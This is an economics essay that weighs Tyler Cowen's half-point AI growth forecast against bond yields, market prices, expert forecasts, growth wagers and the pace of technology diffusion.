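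OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers verify mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

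Cowen was right about what AI could do. His doubt about living standards has barely been tested, because two weeks is too short for a theorem to become a product. Mathematicians had also long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had built many results on it, and people who expect explosive growth never claimed that proving it would raise GDP. But the proof weakens one possible reason for slow growth, that AI can't do original work, so Cowen's forecast now depends more on bottlenecks outside AI.

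Mathematics is also unusually easy to speed up, because proofs need no laboratory. Cowen expects few limits on AI in sciences of that kind, but he doubts that simulation will replace experiments in most others within 20 or 30 years. Even in mathematics, he thinks the outcome will depend mainly on how well mathematicians adapt. He made this argument in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026), a reply to a September statement on AI by Terence Tao and other leading mathematicians. He also expected funding for the subject to rise.

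Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, used the Riemann proof to distinguish a one-time gain from continuing growth. If AI replaced every lawyer by 2030, he wrote, it couldn't replace them all again in 2031. Once machines have solved the problems that mathematicians care about, progress may depend on people finding new ones. Davies was arguing against growth of 20% a year, but the same reasoning applies to Cowen's half a percentage point a year if it is supposed to last fifty years.

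### What GDP leaves out

Cowen believes that the extra leisure AI gives office workers, which GDP doesn't count, is already "pretty large" in total. If AI saves someone two hours in a forty-hour week and they spend those hours working, their output rises by about 5%. If they spend them chatting, their output and paid hours don't change, so neither does measured productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* raises a related doubt about estimates that assume workers use all the time they save productively.

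A drug that cures a disease may be very valuable to patients and still reduce GDP at first, because hospitals sell fewer of the old treatments. Moll and Imas also think GDP may not capture some of AI's benefits.

Smith cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access, and GDP captured those gains poorly too. So it is reasonable to compare measured growth now with measured growth in the 1990s, unless AI's unmeasured benefits turn out to be a much larger share of the total.

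Hidden benefits make it harder to tell whether Cowen's broader view is correct. If growth stays at 2%, he could say that AI has improved life in ways nobody counted. That might be true, but his forecast of 2.5% would still be wrong.

A half-point rise in growth would also be hard to detect statistically, because US growth in a given year commonly differs from its long-run average by about two percentage points. Averaging over ten years cuts the typical error to about 0.6 points (2 ÷ √10), which is still larger than the rise itself. Reducing the error to a quarter of a point would take more than sixty years of data. Growth of 10% or more, by contrast, would be obvious almost immediately.

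### What would change Cowen's mind

Cowen says he would raise his estimate if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI, which could happen much sooner. He sees little of this so far. He complained that American universities still treat AI mainly as a way for students to cheat. AI companies are sending out teams to teach businesses how to use their products, but he thinks that in most sectors nobody knows how to redesign the work. New companies may have to displace the old ones, which could take a generation.

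This test is useful, although Cowen gave no threshold. A hospital clearly meets his condition if it redesigns its admissions, records and staffing around AI, but hardly does if it just buys a chatbot for its staff. Surveys that count users don't show which of these a hospital has done.

The test could also miss faster growth that begins elsewhere. Hellermark asked whether sectors without bottlenecks might make up for the slow ones. Cowen answered that there aren't many such sectors, though some are very important. Fast growth in those sectors alone could push the economy's growth rate past 2.5%.

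## Market prices, expert forecasts and wagers

Investors have to take a view of the future whenever they buy a thirty-year bond. When Patel asked in October 2024 whether growth could speed up sharply, Cowen replied that real interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", which he took to mean that investors were not expecting very rapid growth any time soon.

The real interest rate is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and companies that see profitable projects want to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing both push the rate up. Economists often summarise the savers' side in one line:

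r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists commonly set γ at 1 or 2. If growth rose from 2% to 20%, the real rate would rise by at least 18 percentage points. Cowen's extra half point of growth would raise it by half a point to one point.

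Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI. They argued that fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people save less for a future they don't expect to see. Since long-term real rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. They also compared countries and found higher medium-term real rates where people expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, had found a modest or even negative link.

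Basil Halperin told Beckworth (2026), in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, that investors who expected growth of 10% or 30% would certainly drive interest rates up a lot, but that expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. Normal rates are therefore evidence against an imminent explosion in growth, but they provide almost no evidence on whether Cowen's 2.5% is a better forecast than 5%.

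They are also weaker evidence against a *chance* of explosive growth. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 20% for the last three years of a ten-year bond, the formula with γ at 1 implies that the bond's yield would rise by nearly five percentage points. If they gave that outcome a one-in-five chance, the yield would rise by only about 0.8 points, which could easily go unnoticed among the other changes in bond yields.

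### Why real rates have risen

Real rates have risen since Cowen spoke to Patel, when the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was a little under 2%. By early December 2026 it was 2.95% (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In an opinion column on AI and interest rates, Cowen had made the "bold prediction" that real rates would rise for a considerable time, and so far that looks right.

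If hopes of growth explained the whole increase, the formula would imply that investors expect between half a point and a little over one point of extra growth a year. The low end of that range matches Cowen's number, but the increase has several other explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked it to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates even if the data centres never add much to growth.

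In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) blamed high yields on the US budget deficit instead, because government borrowing is large by historical standards while corporate borrowing is well below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s. He tested this against a sharp fall in AI shares in November. If AI spending had been holding yields up, they should have dropped when investors began to doubt it, but he reported in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that they barely moved. The test covers only one week, though, and investors can lose faith in AI companies' profits without changing their minds about the economy.

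*Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) reports that, by one measure, stronger growth expectations were the main reason yields rose. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes three models in which higher expected short-term rates account for much of the year's increase. Stronger expected growth could explain those higher expected rates, but so could a central bank that simply expects to keep money tight. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to derive a growth forecast from yields.

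### Bond yields around model releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by measuring how US government bond yields moved from six weeks before a new model's release to six weeks after. They used 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. To test whether the movements could be due to chance, they compared them with movements around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

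Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website where people predict when general AI will arrive. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The evidence is good for a window of three weeks on either side of a release. It is weaker for six weeks, where the pooled result is no longer statistically significant once they correct for testing many bonds at once.

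This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts if good news about AI means faster growth. In the study's basic model, an average release either cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. On the first reading, thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when investors were paying ever more for AI companies. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post on an earlier version of the study, gave the answer as "No". The July 2026 version instead concludes that investors may well take transformative AI seriously.

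There are at least three ways to get falling yields out of optimism:

- Caleb Maresca built a model in which the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while everyone else still wants safe bonds. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).
- Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), pointed out that growth also brings better products. If a dollar will buy something wonderful in 2040 that no money can buy now, people have a reason to save more.
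- Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much faster than spending. By their estimate an extra half point of growth would hold US debt near 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. This supports Cowen's claim about the public finances, provided Congress doesn't hand the windfall back in tax cuts.

The third explanation shows that investors' growth forecasts are hard to infer from the direction in which yields moved. Kung and Paron calculate that a tenth of a point of extra growth, fully priced in, would cut yields by about 0.7 points. On that basis, the 0.09-point drop they report for the releases in the earlier version of the study means that investors raised their growth forecast by about a hundredth of a point. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about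 Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download.

Bond prices therefore support Cowen's case less than they seemed to in 2024. If fast growth can leave safe rates flat or push them down, normal rates don't rule it out. The release study also weakens a standard reply to him, that bond traders aren't paying attention to AI, since yields start to move a couple of weeks before a typical release.

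### Share prices and the challenge to place a bet

Share prices are even harder to interpret. A share is worth roughly its dividend divided by (r − g), the interest rate minus the growth rate of dividends. Faster growth raises g, but by the formula above it also raises r. With γ at 1 the two effects cancel, and with γ at 2 faster growth makes shares cheaper relative to their dividends. Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent movement in either the S&P 500 or the chipmaker Nvidia around model releases.

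The value of AI companies gives some evidence about AI profits but little about GDP. If investors want a 5% return, a company worth $2 trillion has to earn about $100 billion a year, or around 0.3% of US GDP. Some of that would be money its customers used to pay to other firms or to their own staff. Several such companies could exist in an economy that grows at 2.5%. The economy could also grow quickly while AI companies are worth little, because competition between AI developers could pass most of the benefit to customers.

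For the same reason, the fall in AI shares in November 2026 is poor evidence for Cowen. According to Brooks, investors were worried about tighter permits and regulation for data centres. The broader S&P 500 was at about 7,290 in early December, roughly a quarter higher than when Cowen called prices normal. That rise of about 10% a year is still normal.

Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI risk to name investments that follow from their beliefs. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied in September that they already had, and that their advice was mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in shares. He wrote that he followed the first tip and did well. Some of his contacts also recommend call options on share indexes with strike prices far above current levels, which pay off only if the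 whole market soars. Yglesias's explanation is that worriers and enthusiasts agree AI will become extremely powerful but disagree about whether it might then kill everyone, an outcome on which no portfolio would pay out.

He predicted that Cowen would not find this satisfactory, and one reason not to is that Nvidia's rise rewarded people who expected AI to improve quickly and companies to spend heavily on it. Cowen also expected AI to improve quickly. The index options are much closer to a bet on explosive growth, and that bet doesn't win if the S&P 500 rises 10% a year. Still, buying Nvidia in 2022 would not have been such good advice if investors had valued AI correctly then, which is a reason to hesitate before treating market prices as conclusive.

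### Half a point among other forecasts

Other economists who estimate AI's effects task by task have reached figures similar to Cowen's or lower. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu put the gain in US total factor productivity at no more than about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. An OECD paper from the same year, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year over a decade. Both estimates depend on which tasks AI could do at the time, and its capabilities have since advanced considerably.

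Moll and Imas, writing in September 2026, assume much more capable AI and still reject double-digit growth. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds dramatic, takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. Cowen's forecast would make the economy 45% larger in 15 years, compared with 35% without the added growth from AI.

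Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once: AI must automate work across the whole economy quickly; people must keep spending on what it automates; firms must find buyers and be willing to invest; AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much; and automated research must make technology advance explosively. Lists like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is, since the conditions aren't independent. An AI that automates most of the economy in a few years would probably be good at research as well. But better AI wouldn't obviously satisfy the second and third conditions, which depend on customers. Moll and Imas also say that their 4–5% baseline isn't a forecast.

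The optimists they quote are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI could push growth to 10–15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is in between. He predicted 3–5% when Cowen interviewed him in March 2025, according to the introduction to *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Cowen, 2025). The economist Gad Levanon expects 3–4% through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The last column of the table shows how large the economy would be if each rate lasted ten years.

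| Who | Growth a year | Measure and horizon | Economy after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | 2.5% | US growth, over decades | 1.3 |
| Levanon | 3–4% | Average US GDP growth through 2031 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Clark, 2025 | 3–5% | Economic growth, no date given | 1.3–1.6 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Baseline for advanced economies, next 10–15 years | 1.5–1.6 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | What AI could bring, no date given | 2.6–4.0 |
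| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | What the coming decade could see | 13.8 |

In October 2026, Clark argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Anthropic's own model puts GDP at $44.4 trillion in its extreme case and $34.1 trillion in its modest case, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). Clark's $44 trillion implies much faster growth than his earlier 3–5%, but it doesn't necessarily replace that figure, because he was describing what might happen under special conditions.

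The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, found that roughly four in five people in each group it asked expected no dramatic change in the world by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reported. Cowen would agree with them, but so could someone who expects 4% growth, because after four years the economy would be only 8% larger than it would be with 2% growth.

### The 15% wager

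*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Moll and Andrew Ho that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, would rise by at least 15% within a year at some point up to the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side staked $240,000, odds of four to one.

The bettors measure growth in output per person from the highest quarter recorded at least a year earlier, so regaining ground lost in a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104, it would be more than 15% above its low but only 4% above its earlier peak. The bettors count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. They also adjust the stakes for inflation.

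According to a November report by EconoTimes, Patel later joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson joined Moll's. The report also gives Moll's stake as $80,000, twice the August figure. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll.

At these odds, MacAskill's side expects to profit if the chance of a 15% year is above 20%, and Moll's if it is below. The bet doesn't show that anyone believes the chance is exactly 20%. The odds also don't measure how likely Cowen's half-point estimate is to be right. If output per person grew by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would almost double and Cowen's forecast would be far too low, but Moll would still win the bet.

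A similar bet gives the optimists more time. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan also offered to bet against Barnett on growth, even though he expected to lose an earlier AI bet with him. Like Cowen, Caplan had seen AI progress faster than he expected and still doubted that growth would be explosive.

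### Trusting each group of experts on its own subject

Cowen trusts AI researchers on how good AI will become, a subject on which he thinks most economists are "asleep". He trusts scholars of diffusion on how fast technologies spread, and thinks AI researchers are "basically totally wrong" about that. He told Patel that combining the two views leads him to expect AI to be amazing in the long run but a tough slog until then.

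The rule is sensible if a technology's capability and the speed of its adoption are separate questions. They were largely separate for the dynamo, which couldn't help factory owners redesign their buildings around it. But AI can write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, train the staff and suggest how to reorganise their work. So if AI researchers are right about capability, as Cowen believes, they may also be partly right about speed. Diffusion scholars have studied printing, electricity and computers, none of which could help with its own adoption. Cowen also says that these scholars never expect a rapid take-off. Experts who always predict slow adoption will be wrong about the first technology that spreads quickly, however often they have been right before.

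Cowen asked Clark how a government department could ever replace half its staff with AI, since it would first have to hire people who knew how to do it. Clark answered that this would work only once AI was powerful enough to help plan the change, and that it would then depend on political will. He thought government might move faster than Cowen expected and that large, established companies might resist more.

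Clark's own examples suggest that AI did little of the adopting in 2025. He told Cowen that Anthropic still sent people to sell its model Claude because people like to do business with people. When his baby bumped its head, he consulted Claude while he dialled the nurse, but he still needed a human to get anything prescribed. He also saw a high chance of a political movement to protect human jobs by law.

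Adoption needs both know-how and permission. AI can supply the know-how, so the historical record probably overstates how long that part will take. Permission has to come from regulators, managers, professional bodies and voters, and the record of earlier technologies is still a reasonable guide to how long that takes. Nobody knows how much of the forty years that electricity needed went to each. Cowen's forecast implies a total gain of 22% over forty years. If AI halved the time and the total gain stayed the same, growth would rise by a full percentage point a year for twenty years, double his estimate.
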